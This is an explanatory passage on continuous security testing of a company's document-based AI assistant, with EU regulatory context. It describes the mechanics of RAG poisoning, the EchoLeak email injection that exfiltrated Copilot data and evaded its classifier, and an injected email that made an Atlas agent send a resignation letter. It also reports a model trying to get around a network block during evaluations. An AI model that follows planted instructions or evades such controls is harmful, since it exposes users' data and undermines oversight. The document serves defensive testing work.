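A memo can leak even if no answer quotes it. Suppose a contractor asks whether the Leeds office is safe, and 14 of 100 answers from copy A suggest that it may close, compared with four of 100 from copy B, all without quoting the memo. If the memo had no influence, a difference at least this large would occur only 2.4% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The testers should repeat the question with new runs before concluding that the memo leaked, especially if they have compared many questions.

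A more sensitive check compares what the search component passes to the model. If the model's entire input, including the retrieved passages, is the same for both copies, the forbidden documents cannot have affected the answer. This check needs no repeated runs, and its result still holds after the company replaces the model, provided the new model sends the same searches.

The passages can differ even when no forbidden text reaches the model. Suppose the software finds the ten passages most similar to the question and then deletes those the contractor isn't allowed to read. If a new salary memo ranks third, it pushes a readable passage out of the ten, and the contractor gets a different answer. Someone who noticed the change could infer that a relevant forbidden document exists. Software can avoid this by removing forbidden documents before ranking the rest. Some search methods also give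 more weight to words that are rare across the whole collection, so a forbidden document can slightly alter the ranking of permitted ones.

The test has several blind spots:

- It takes the table of permissions as correct. If HR mistakenly marks the payroll as readable by contractors, the payroll counts as a permitted document and the test passes.
- It says nothing about hostile text in documents the role may read, such as a CV that a manager opens.
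- It covers only the questions the testers ask, and a contractor with more patience may find a better one.
- It does not detect inferences from permitted documents. A contractor who can read the total wage bill before and after one person joins can work out that person's salary.
- It keeps the permitted documents fixed. If a manager's assistant saves a summary of the payroll in a shared folder, the secret becomes part of a document that everyone may read.

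### How a planted text reaches the model

Most assistants that answer from company files use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, describe its basic form, to which many products add the splitting and reranking in this list:

1. The software splits each document into passages, called chunks, and converts each chunk into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
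2. When a user asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and finds the *k* chunks with the most similar numbers.
3. A reranker, another model that reads the question and a chunk together, scores those chunks more carefully and keeps the best few.
4. The software places these chunks next to the question, and the language model writes an answer from them.

Planted text enters at the first step, when the software indexes whatever it finds in the files. It has no effect until someone asks a question it seems relevant to, possibly months later.

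An assistant can become unsafe when its source documents change, even if its model, prompt, tools and code stay the same. Its answers depend on which passages rank highest in retrieval, so a single new document can displace the passages on which a tested answer relied. Deleting a document can also change which passages reach the model. If the software retrieves five passages and a hostile one has always ranked sixth, removing an old policy that ranked above it moves the hostile passage into the top five.

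### PoisonedRAG and its limits

PoisonedRAG was the first systematic attack of this kind. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds a few texts to the database without being able to read the database or query the model. The texts contain false information but no instructions, so a filter that looks for instructions won't detect them.

Each planted text has to rank high enough for the search to return it, and then lead the model to the false answer. Zou and colleagues used a separate part for each purpose and joined them. The part meant to raise the ranking was the question itself. GPT-4 wrote the other part, a passage of about 30 words, and the researchers asked for a new one if it failed to mislead a model on its own. In one example, the question was who runs OpenAI, and the passage said that Tim Cook had left Apple to become OpenAI's chief executive.

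The model gave the false answer to 97 of 100 test questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, after five texts per question were planted in a database of 2,681,468 texts. Each planted text combined the question with a false passage. Texts with only the question worked 3% of the time, and texts with only the false passage worked 69% of the time.

But the conditions favoured the attacker. The software retrieved five texts and the attacker had planted five, so 96% of the texts the model received were the attacker's. The documents were also short enough to index without splitting, and *Confundo* (2026) reports that earlier attacks work only when splitting isn't needed.

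In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the PoisonedRAG attack against GPT-4o. With simple retrieval, the attack succeeded on 88.20% of questions from the same set. When they added document splitting and reranking, its success rate fell to 13.25%. Splitting can separate the part of a poisoned document that ranks well from the part that misleads, and rerankers rank passages higher when they answer the question directly.

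The researchers then adapted the attack so that every chunk makes sense on its own, still scores well with the reranker and works when documents are split in different ways. The adapted attack succeeded 92.19% of the time in the same setting. Four published defences left its success rate between 65% and 86%, depending on the model and the questions. The attacker could practise on open models similar to those in the target system. Even so, a company whose system resists PoisonedRAG has learned little about how it would perform against an attacker who knows that companies split and rerank their documents.

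More recent attacks need only one document. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, planted a single text for each of 921 questions and tested four designs with the same model, GPT-5-mini. "Plain retrieval" gives the model ten passages at once. In the "agent" design, the model decides what to search for and can search again. In the "recursive" design, it works through a much larger set of passages by writing small programs. In the "debate" design, ten copies of the model each read one passage and then argue.

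Korn compared an ordinary document that contains a wrong answer with a persuasive one that dismisses the correct answer as outdated. The success rates cover only questions that the design answered correctly before any document was planted.

| Design | Correct without planted text | Ordinary wrong document succeeds | Persuasive document succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 92.0% | 30.7% | 81.9% |
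| Agent | 92.4% | 9.4% | 43.8% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 28.0% | 45.5% |

The first three designs were almost equally accurate without an attack, so an accuracy test would not have shown how differently they respond to a planted document. Korn did not adapt the attack to any of the designs, so the recursive design may lose its lead against an attack adapted to it. The results for ordinary wrong documents matter to the company even if nobody attacks it, because an old travel policy left in a folder can mislead the assistant in the same way.

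*ToxicRAG* (2026) also uses one document, which presents the false answer as recent news and cites supposed authorities. It had the highest success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set. The models were small, with four to eight billion parameters, and the databases were samples, so the result is weak evidence about a large commercial product. But the paper also found that a planted document could change the answer without being the top search result. Testers who inspect only the first result would miss such a document.

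### EchoLeak

PoisonedRAG changes what an assistant tells its user. In 2025, the security company Aim Labs showed that a planted text could also make Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used commercial assistant, send private data to an outsider. Copilot answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim Labs found the flaw.

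The attacker had no account at the victim's company and no access to Copilot, and only had to send an employee an email containing instructions for the model. Later, when the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question, its search retrieved the email along with internal documents. The model followed the instructions and put the most sensitive information available to it into a web address in its answer. The employee's software automatically contacted that address to load an image, which sent the data to the attacker. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

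Microsoft had defences against each stage. A classifier looked for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links, and the browser could load images only from approved sites. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that the classifier would have caught an email that openly told Copilot to ignore its instructions. Aim Labs worded the email as a request to the human recipient and found ways around the other defences. Each safeguard could have passed a test with familiar attacks while the full attack still worked.

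Ravia calls the message an "underprivileged email" because it came from outside the company but still directed a search of internal information. The attacker had no role in the system, but the instructions took effect with the employee's rights. The damage would therefore have depended on which employee asked the question.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers in May. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the official record, gives Microsoft's severity rating as 9.3 out of 10 and lists no known exploitation. It gives no version number for the affected product, which Microsoft alone hosts. A customer who tested Copilot in February could not have used the record to tell which version they had tested or on which day Microsoft applied the fix.

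Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first prompt injection to cause concrete data theft from a production AI system, though the only known thefts were demonstrations by researchers. The programmer Willison (2025) considers it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. His view of the method seems more accurate, and the new feature was that the victim did nothing unusual.

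### Tests when documents change

The company can attach small tests to changes in the index.

When a document is added, software can record where it came from and who could edit it. It can also compare the text a person sees with the text the indexer extracts, which exposes white lettering on a white page. Software can scan for injected instructions too, but this would miss false facts and might well miss an email like the one used in EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside content separate from internal documents in the model's input, and acknowledge that this makes the assistant less useful. For the company, this could mean that a session can't both read a CV and open the payroll.

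Another check, which needs no language model, is to run perhaps 500 common questions against the old and new versions of an index before the new one goes live. The company then lists the questions whose top passages have changed. A PoisonedRAG text would stand out if its question were on the list, because it repeats the question word for word. A document that suddenly ranks high for many unrelated questions also deserves attention. Aim Labs wrote the EchoLeak email to cover many workplace topics so that more questions would retrieve it.

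**Permission checks after re-indexing.** When software splits a document into chunks, it has to copy the document's permissions to each one. Errors can arise when the company rebuilds the index, moves a folder or removes someone's access. The company can check every chunk against the current permissions of its source file. With 40,000 chunks and three roles, this takes 120,000 comparisons, which a computer can make quickly enough that sampling is unnecessary. The testers should also remove a test user's access to a marker document and measure how long the assistant continues to quote it.

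Testers can check how the model responds to hostile text in the new document index by planting harmless instructions, such as a request to end the answer with the word "juniper". They put the instructions in realistic documents from each source, in a copy of the index that staff don't use, and then ask ordinary questions in each user role.

Testers should record separately whether the search retrieved the planted text and whether the model followed it. The chance that an attack succeeds is the chance of retrieval multiplied by the chance that the model follows the text once it is retrieved. In Korn's experiment with plain retrieval, the ordinary wrong document reached the model for about 61.5% of questions, and the model gave the wrong answer to 52.1% of those. The product is 32%, close to the measured overall rate of 32.8%.

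Suppose the model never writes "juniper" in 200 replays. If all 200 retrieved the instruction, the upper limit on how often the model follows it is 1.5%. If only 30 did, the limit is 9.5%, because the other 170 runs didn't test whether the model would follow it. A model may also add a harmless word but refuse to send out a payroll, or ignore a crude request but follow a persuasive one. The replay is therefore better at detecting a change between two versions of the index than at measuring the risk of a real attack.

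Sampling is a poor way to find one hostile file. If 300 files arrive overnight and one is hostile, testers who examine 30 at random will miss it 90% of the time. The company should run the quick entry checks on every file and use replay to measure how the system behaves when a check fails.

### Memory as a document source

Some assistants store notes from earlier conversations and retrieve them in later ones. These notes belong in the table of roles and documents because the model reads them much as it reads a file. Natanzi and Tang recommend keeping each user's notes separate.

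Suppose a manager discusses the invented employee's salary and the assistant saves the figure as a note in the team's shared memory. The permission on the salary record is still correct, but a contractor can now learn the figure from the note. To prevent this, the software can let a user read a note only if that user may read every document that contributed to it. Testers can extend the unchanged-answer test to cover this. They log in as a manager and hold the same conversation with each copy of the index, then log in as a contractor and compare the answers from the two copies.

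An attack can also remain in the assistant's memory after the hostile document is deleted. If a planted text causes the assistant to save a note such as "send invoices to this address as well", deleting the text leaves the note in place. To test for this, testers can plant a document containing a harmless instruction and a request to remember it, let the assistant read the document, delete it and start a new session. If the assistant still follows the instruction, the company has to search the memory as well as the files whenever it removes a hostile document.

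Test accounts are usually new, so the assistant has no saved memories for them, whereas an employee may have used it for six months. A test passed on a new account therefore doesn't show how the assistant behaves with that employee's saved memories. Testers can make the test more realistic by copying the memories of a few long-standing users, with their consent, and running the replay with those copies. They should also include someone who has changed roles, because the assistant may still hold notes from a user's time as a manager that the same user should not be able to read as a contractor.

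## Running security testing as a continuing process

In October the company starts treating security testing as a continuing process. It wants someone to notice each change to the assistant, identify which conclusions it affects, rerun the relevant tests and fix any problems they find. Each fix changes the assistant again, so the process has no natural end.

### Knowing what is running

The company first needs a configuration record, a dated list of everything that determines the assistant's behaviour. It includes the exact model identifier and settings, the system prompt, a hash of each tool description, the permission table, the safeguard thresholds and the version of the document index. Testers attach the record to every result so they can later tell whether two results came from the same system.

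Chishti and colleagues recommend storing the model's identifier and the time of the run with each result. They could only do this approximately in their trial, because Claude's web interface showed a model name but no fixed version. The company should test through the same API that its assistant uses and, if the provider offers dated versions, use one instead of a name that always points to the latest model. The company then decides when to upgrade, although the provider can still change the software that runs the model.

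A common mistake is to record the settings someone intended instead of those the system used, as happened with Gray Swan's mislabelled "thinking" runs. The test program should read the settings from the running system and log which model answered each request.

Providers announce some changes, but their notices help only if they reach someone besides the billing contact. To catch unannounced changes, the company can compare the hashes every day and repeat a small set of prompts and attacks every week. It can also watch for jumps in refusals, answer length or the number of tool calls. A jump shows that something has changed, which is a reason to run the security tests and check whether security has declined.

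### Which tests a change calls for

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, treats instability under change as a risk in its own right, alongside privacy failures and deliberate misuse. Zhou matches each kind of risk to particular tests. The company can do the same for each kind of change:

| Change | Conclusion in doubt | Tests to run | Evidence that still holds |
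|---|---|---|---|
| New model version or system prompt | The assistant ignores hostile instructions | Old attacks and attacks the developers have never seen | Permission checks in software, blocks on outside recipients |
| New tool | No private data can leave | Scenarios for each new route, old attacks | Permission checks on files |
| New role or access rights | Users get only what they may read | Marker documents, permission check on every chunk | Blocks on outside recipients |
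| New or deleted documents | Searches return safe, permitted passages | Entry checks, comparison of 500 common questions | Results on how the model handles a given text |
| Changed safeguard | Blocked attacks stay blocked, and the intended model answers | Injection tests with a separate rate for each answering model | Permission checks on files |

The map will be incomplete. If a change fits no row, the company should assume that it affects every conclusion until an engineer determines otherwise. Some changes also create a legal duty to reassess the system.

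### Old attacks and hidden attacks

A retained suite is a collection of past successful attacks that testers rerun after each change to check whether an old weakness has returned. The company's suite was empty in March, so it starts with any successful attacks testers have found since. The company also keeps the 1,000 attacks that failed in March.

An old attack can fail even though the weakness it exploited remains. For example, an attack that tells the assistant to use a tool called "send_mail" may stop working when a developer renames the tool. Testers should therefore store the attacker's goal and technique with the text of each attack, and update the text when such details change. They can also occasionally run the test suite on a deliberately weakened copy of the assistant, with an older model and no safeguards. If no attack succeeds on that copy either, the suite probably no longer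 measures anything useful.

A held-out suite contains attacks that nobody uses for training or tuning, so it still measures resistance to attacks the system was not fitted to. Someone outside the development team keeps the suite and tells the developers only how many attacks succeeded. If developers need to see an attack to repair the weakness, testers move it to the retained suite and write a new one to replace it. The attacks are easy to reveal by accident, because a developer searching the test logs for an unrelated bug may read them there.

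### Why suites wear out

Developers train new models on known attacks. OpenAI has trained each production model since GPT-5.3 with increasingly strong automated attackers, and its latest models score near the maximum on commonly used robustness tests. Anthropic replaced its main injection benchmark in June 2026 because recent Claude models had scored near the maximum for several releases. Testers need new attacks to tell whether such a score reflects real resistance or familiarity with the attacks in the test.

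Repeatedly using a held-out test suite to choose between versions can make its results misleading, even if nobody reads the attacks. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a system prompt on the same 100 held-out attacks and keeps the best. If every version has a true attack success rate of 5% and their results are independent, there is a 92% chance that the best one will show 2% or less. That lower rate would be due to luck, and the assistant would be no more secure than before. The company should compare prompts on other attacks and run the held-out suite only on the version it intends to release.

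The model may also recognise that it is being tested. In Anthropic's most realistic test of misalignment and misuse, Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 6% of runs, significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic has so far found that this recognition has only modest effects on behaviour, and the test did not measure resistance to injection. Still, an assistant might be more careful with an inbox of five obviously invented emails than with a real one, so testers should build scenarios from realistic documents.

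Comparisons between models are also biased, because models targeted in Gray Swan's competitions tend to score worse on the resulting benchmark than equally secure models that weren't targeted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both targets. Anthropic warns that their scores are not directly comparable with those of the other models, but doesn't estimate the size of the bias.

The company's retained attacks can bias the comparison in either direction. They favour a replacement model at first, but favour the current version once developers have repaired the assistant against them.

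### A search that learns from each result

Testers also have to look for attacks that are in neither suite. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses each result to choose the next test. One model, the challenger, writes a test, the target responds, and a third model judges the response.

CART begins with a test in each of 12 risk categories. It then spends more of its budget on categories where it has found failures, but keeps checking the others. To choose a category, the program draws a random number for each one from the distribution

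Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1)

where *n* is the number of tests so far and *f* the number of failures, and takes the category with the highest draw. A category with three failures in ten tests has an average draw of 0.33, and one with no failures in 20 tests has an average of 0.05. The program therefore usually returns to the weak category, but the clean one occasionally wins. About every fourth test starts from a known case. The challenger must also vary features such as the setting, language or format, so that the search doesn't settle into rewording one successful test.

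Zhang and colleagues tried CART on seven models. Each run had 1,000 tests for text cases and 3,200 for agents with simulated tools. CART found more failures than replaying the stored prompts did for every model where the two were compared. The difference was largest for agents, where replay found almost none. The failure categories include invented facts and unnecessary refusals, so not all the failures concern security.

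CART's failure rate can't be used as an attack success rate because the method is designed to find weak spots. In one run of 99 tests, 58 of the 87 tests after the initial round went to two categories. The company could use this kind of search to find attacks, but it needs a fixed set of tests to compare releases.

The results also depend heavily on which models serve as the challenger, which writes the tests, and the judge. With Kimi K2.6 as the target, tests by GPT-5.5 produced failures 57.8% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% for tests by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even with GPT-5.5 writing all the tests, the rate ranged from 27.7% to 77.0% depending on the judge. Each pairing ran only once and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so small differences may be due to chance. But the gap between the two challengers is large enough that a company with a weak one could run the loop for months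 and find few failures.

### OpenAI's repair loop for Atlas

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a loop that includes repair. Atlas was a web browser with an agent that could click, type and read pages on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning to find injections against it:

1. The attacker proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator.
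2. The simulator runs the agent on the injected text and returns a full record of its reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker revises the injection and repeats the simulation several times before it commits to a final attack.
4. OpenAI trains an updated agent on the successful attacks, giving priority to those that still work.
5. Engineers use the records to improve the monitoring, the instructions and the other safeguards around the model.

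OpenAI's own attacker can see the agent's reasoning, which is hidden from outsiders, so it learns more from each failure than a criminal would. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email while working on the task and sent the resignation letter.

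The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. In response to a new class of attacks, OpenAI released a retrained agent with stronger safeguards to all Atlas users in December 2025. This is good evidence that a developer can find and repair weaknesses before anyone reports them, but weaker evidence that Atlas became much safer. The announcement doesn't include attack success rates from before and after the update, or describe any test using attacks that were left out of the retraining.

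OpenAI later built GPT-Red, though it hasn't said whether the Atlas attacker was one of its forerunners. According to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, Atlas was due to stop working on August 9, 2026, about 30 days after the planned announcement. The agent's functions moved to ChatGPT and Codex, with support for multiple tabs, downloads and account logins. The old attacks are still useful for testing the new products, but a clean result for Atlas doesn't cover those products, because downloads and logins give an attacker new things to exploit.

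Two days before the planned end, Antipov (2026) reported in *Доверили ИИ-агенту ежедневную рутину* that a hidden command in Hebrew had got past the defences of Atlas and other AI browsers. One successful attack can't show whether OpenAI's loop had made attacks rarer. It does suggest that the company could easily extend its search by translating its old attacks into other languages.

### Paying outsiders to attack

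A bug bounty pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a week-long one for Claude Sonnet 5, in which expert red-teamers competed for prizes by attacking several developers' models. Of the 11 new scenarios, four involved various tools, four involved coding agents and three involved agents that operate a screen. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. Each could submit at most one successful attack per scenario and model, so nobody could collect more prizes by repeating an attack on the same target.

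| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.08% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.66% |

Because submissions were limited, the rates reflect how hard it was to find an attack more than how reliable the attack was once found. A participant who fails 19 times, succeeds once and moves on has a success rate of 5%, even if the final attack would work every time. Anthropic also describes the denominator in two ways, as unique attacks and as all valid attempts. The figures are better for ranking the models than for predicting an attacker's chances of success.

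The two best models tied overall, but their results differed between coding agents and other tools. Attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.1% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 0.41% against Opus 4.8. With other tools, attacks succeeded 0.35% of the time against Sonnet 5 and never against Opus 4.8. Anthropic tested its own models without the extra protections in its products, whereas other developers' models ran in their production configuration.

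Participants in the bounty attacked all the models during the same week, which avoids much of the bias from targeting only some of them. The bounty also helps to check the June coding test, where the comparison was biased because Shade had trained against Sonnet 4.6. In that test, Shade succeeded 12.71% of the time against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.31% against Sonnet 5, a 41-fold difference. In the bounty's coding scenarios, the difference was 33-fold. The attackers and scenarios differed, so this is rough evidence, but it suggests that most of the improvement was real.

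### Deciding on a release and checking repairs

A release gate is a rule, fixed before testing, that defines which results block a release. Chishti and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant. Its database code must pass more than 95% of the tests, its structured output must always have the right format, and its code must contain no security violations. Each requirement applies separately, so better formatting can't make up for worse security.

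They acknowledge that they set their own thresholds by intuition. A requirement of "no violations" also means little without a number of attempts. Chishti and colleagues ran each prompt at most five times, and even after five clean runs the upper limit on the failure rate is 45%. The company's gate therefore has to specify the number of attempts and how many may succeed. It should also name the person who may waive the rule, since someone is likely to ask for a waiver shortly before a launch.

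When a test finds a successful attack, engineers should look for every point where they could have stopped it. In the CV scenario, the assistant might not have needed access to the payroll, or the mail server could have blocked the outside address. Adding a sentence to the system prompt is usually the quickest fix, but it relies on the same model that has just followed the attacker's instructions.

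Testers then rerun the attack. If it originally worked one time in five, it will fail three times in a row 51% of the time even without a repair. After 59 failures in a row, the upper limit on its success rate is 5%, at 95% confidence. Testers should also try other wordings of the attack, in case the repair blocks only the original wording, and check that the assistant still completes normal work.

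OpenAI's *The Defense Factory*, which covers repairs to the company's ordinary software, cautions that marking a finding as complete does not mean anyone has independently verified the fix. Someone other than the engineer who wrote the repair should close the case. Once the repair has passed, the team adds the attack to the retained suite.

### Monitoring and expiry dates

Some failures appear only in use. While monitoring its own staff's use of Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model had, in rare cases, tried to get around a network block during evaluations, for example by loading a copy of a forbidden website. Some of these attempts succeeded. A company can check its own assistant's logs for similar surprises, such as an email sent to a new address right after the assistant read an outside document. It can then turn each confirmed case into a test.

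The less a system is used, the less a lack of alerts shows about its security. Anthropic notes that it learned less than usual from monitoring Sonnet 5 because staff had used the model so little. If only three managers use the company's assistant, a month without alerts is weak evidence that managers' sessions are secure. Too many alerts are also a problem, because staff will stop reading them.

Every result also needs an expiry date, after which the company checks it again before relying on it. An old result may still be right, but the company may have missed a change to the system or a new method of attack. If there is a 10% chance each month that it misses something important, the chance that it has done so at least once is 27% after three months and 47% after six. On those invented figures, three months is a reasonable limit for results that depend on the model's behaviour. A known change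 can make a result out of date much sooner. The expiry date serves no purpose if teams extend it without running a test or checking what has changed.

### A written argument that changes with the evidence

The company needs a way to use all these results to decide whether to keep the assistant running. Engineers in other industries use a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. They usually write it before the system goes into service and rarely revise it.

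*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a partly automated method for keeping safety arguments up to date. The method links the claims in an argument to the current state of the AI system and to measured indicators, so that a change in either prompts a review of the claims that depend on it. The approach comes from self-driving cars, and the paper demonstrates it on an argument about AI models' ability to assist cyberattacks. Cârlan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't tell whether the original argument was sound, and that this remains a concern.

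Anthropic revises its arguments by hand. Its Risk Reports assess the danger from all its models together, and the system card for each major new model explains whether that model changes the latest assessment. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a new analysis if a model is significantly more capable than all those already analysed. The Sonnet 5 card concludes that alignment risk is very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. These documents cover catastrophic risks, but the company could use the same method for prompt injection.

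The company might claim that an outsider who plants text can't obtain the payroll, because the mail server and the calendar refuse outside recipients and the model resisted 1,000 attacks. After a model upgrade, the test result no longer supports that claim, but the blocks on outside recipients remain in place, so the company may reasonably keep the assistant running while it tests the new model.

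A second claim, that an outsider can't make the assistant cancel meetings, depends entirely on how the model behaves. Nothing supports that claim after the upgrade, so the company should switch off cancellations until the tests are done. If the company combined the two claims into one statement that the assistant is secure, nobody could tell from it that only cancellations have to stop.

### Six months of tests for the company's assistant

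From October to March, the company expects two new model versions, one new tool and four changes to the prompt, settings or safeguards. It has 50 scenarios from March, ten retained attacks found since then, and 60 held-out scenarios written by an outside tester.

| When | Tests | Attempts each time | Times | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every week | One attempt in each March scenario, five with each retained attack | 100 | 26 | 2,600 |
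| Change to prompt, settings or safeguards | Four attempts in each March scenario, ten with each retained attack | 300 | 4 | 1,200 |
| New tool | The same 300, plus 20 attempts in each of 20 new scenarios | 700 | 1 | 700 |
| New model version | All 1,000 March attacks, ten attempts with each retained attack, ten in each held-out scenario | 1,700 | 2 | 3,400 |
| Every quarter | Adaptive search with 100 attempts in each of ten scenarios, and a week of outside experts | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 |

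The total is 9,900 attempts, not counting the experts' own. At Bhardwaj's estimate for complex agents, these attempts would cost about $50,000 to $150,000, though the company's shorter tasks may cost less. The document and permission checks run automatically every day and need no attack attempts. The company times both model upgrades to coincide with the quarterly tests, so that each new model is attacked by the experts and through adaptive search before staff use it.

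The weekly test mainly detects large unannounced changes. If such a change raised the attack success rate to 3%, a week's 100 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. If the rate rose to only 1%, the chance would be 63% in one week and 98% over four weeks. But a success doesn't prove that anything has changed. At a steady rate of 0.1%, which the March test couldn't rule out, the company should expect two or three successes in 26 weeks of testing (2,600 attempts).

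The company writes down its stopping rule before the first run:

- A confirmed leak of HR or finance data blocks the release at once. Testers still finish the planned attempts, so that engineers see every weakness before they start repairs.
- Any other success goes to a named reviewer, and the release waits for a repair or a written waiver.
- A suite passes when testers have completed all the planned attempts with no confirmed success. Nobody may add attempts afterwards to make a failure look rarer.
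- In the adaptive search, testers add another 100 attempts to a scenario if the last 100 produced a new technique that worked, up to a limit of 300. If new techniques are still appearing at 300, the result counts as inconclusive and the experts take over.
- If a weekly attack succeeds, testers repeat it 20 times that day and check the configuration record. If they can't explain the success, they treat the assistant as a new model version and run all 1,700 attempts.

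If all 60 held-out scenarios resist ten attempts each, the upper limit on the share of similar scenarios where an attack would succeed within ten attempts is 4.9%. That is only slightly better than the 5.8% from March, but it applies to the new model and to scenarios the developers have never seen. To save money, the company can run the weekly test every two weeks, which cuts 1,300 attempts but delays some discoveries by a week. It should not drop the held-out suite, because the developers already know all the other fixed attacks.

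### Whether automation displaces expert testers

Critics of automated testing fear that repeated passes create false confidence, because every run of the same test misses the same problems. A manager who sees 26 clean weekly results may take them as growing evidence of security and conclude that the company no longer needs outside experts.

For Sonnet 5, Anthropic used only automated tests of chemical and biological risks in place of expert red-teaming sessions, since the model didn't exceed earlier ones in capability. That is a defensible use of scarce experts, but experts also find failures that automated tests may not cover. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that crafted content could get around a restrictive ChatGPT setting through a flaw in the preview of web code, which OpenAI has since patched. A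 test suite that checks only whether the model obeys injected instructions could easily miss a flaw in how the product displays the model's output.

OpenAI's automated attacker for Atlas found strategies that its human testers had missed, and no group of experts could repeat thousands of attacks after every update. Developers still use outside experts, however. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) traces the company's external testing back to the launch of its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use its models as tools to attack its own systems.

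The critics are right that clean automated results can give false comfort, and the risk that automated tests will displace the experts depends on who controls the budget. The company should pay for the experts' two weeks from a separate budget that clean automated results can't reduce. It should ask them to spend most of that time on routes the suites don't cover, without first showing them the automated results. After each visit, the company can count how many of the experts' successful attacks the automated tests had missed. If the experts find six and the tests had missed all six, the clean weekly results deserve much less weight.

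## When rules and standards require a new assessment

The company wrote its own rules for retesting its assistant. For medical devices, payment systems and some other products, a law or standard specifies when an old assessment is no longer valid. These laws and standards differ in what they treat as a change, who classifies it and how much earlier evidence an assessor may reuse.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

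The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider, usually the system's developer, must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

*Article 43* of the AI Act, on the European Commission's website, requires a new assessment of the system after a "substantial modification", even if its current user just continues to use it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank on regulation, explains that a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

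The explanatory Recital 128, on the European Commission's website, goes further than the definition and includes any change that *may* affect compliance, such as a new operating system. Any new model version may affect resistance to prompt injection, so the recital's wording would require a new assessment after almost every upgrade. Under the definition, the provider first has to test the new version to find out whether it needs a new assessment.

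The provider first decides whether a new assessment is necessary, although an authority may later disagree. The provider would also pay for the assessment and, for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, carry it out without an outside body.

The provider can keep some of its evidence. CERRE cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's guide to EU product rules, under which nobody has to repeat tests on aspects that the modification did not affect. This works well for a permission check in ordinary code but less well for a new model, because nobody can tell from the change itself which of the model's behaviours it affected.

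A customer becomes the provider and takes over these duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes an ordinary system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The original provider must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

Article 43 exempts changes from reassessment if the system continues to learn in use and the provider determined and documented the changes at the first assessment. The recital describes such learning as automatic adaptation, so the exemption is poorly suited to a vendor that replaces one model with another. CERRE leaves this case open because the answer depends partly on what the first assessment anticipated. Providers can choose how broadly to define that assessment, and if they could include any future model, the reassessment requirement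 would have little effect.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour. Under a 2026 amendment, a system can meet the cybersecurity requirements by satisfying certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on digital products. CERRE describes draft guidance on that law under which manufacturers check whether an update gives attackers new ways in or changes how likely or harmful a known risk is. These criteria would single out the company's calendar link much more clearly than a general question about compliance. Providers must also monitor high-risk systems after release according to a written plan. The Commission must issue guidance and a template for that plan by September 2, 2027.

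### Postponed dates and older systems

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Systems already in use on those dates generally come under the requirements only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A private employer that installs a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without an assessment, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. Redesigning the tool to make it more secure might bring it under the full set of requirements. Owners don't have to reassess all their old systems at once, but they also have a reason to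 put off improvements.

### Model updates under the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for developers of the most powerful models. The code is voluntary and applies to models, not the products customers build with them. A developer that signs it sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the model's "systemic" risks (large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons) are acceptable.

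The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation no longer holds. The Code's examples include further training, access to new tools, a material change in how products use the model, and serious incidents. They also include improvements in test methods that suggest the old assessment was materially inaccurate. An assessment can therefore become outdated even if the model stays the same. A stronger attack tool, such as the newer version of Shade, could make an assessment outdated if it revealed a systemic risk.

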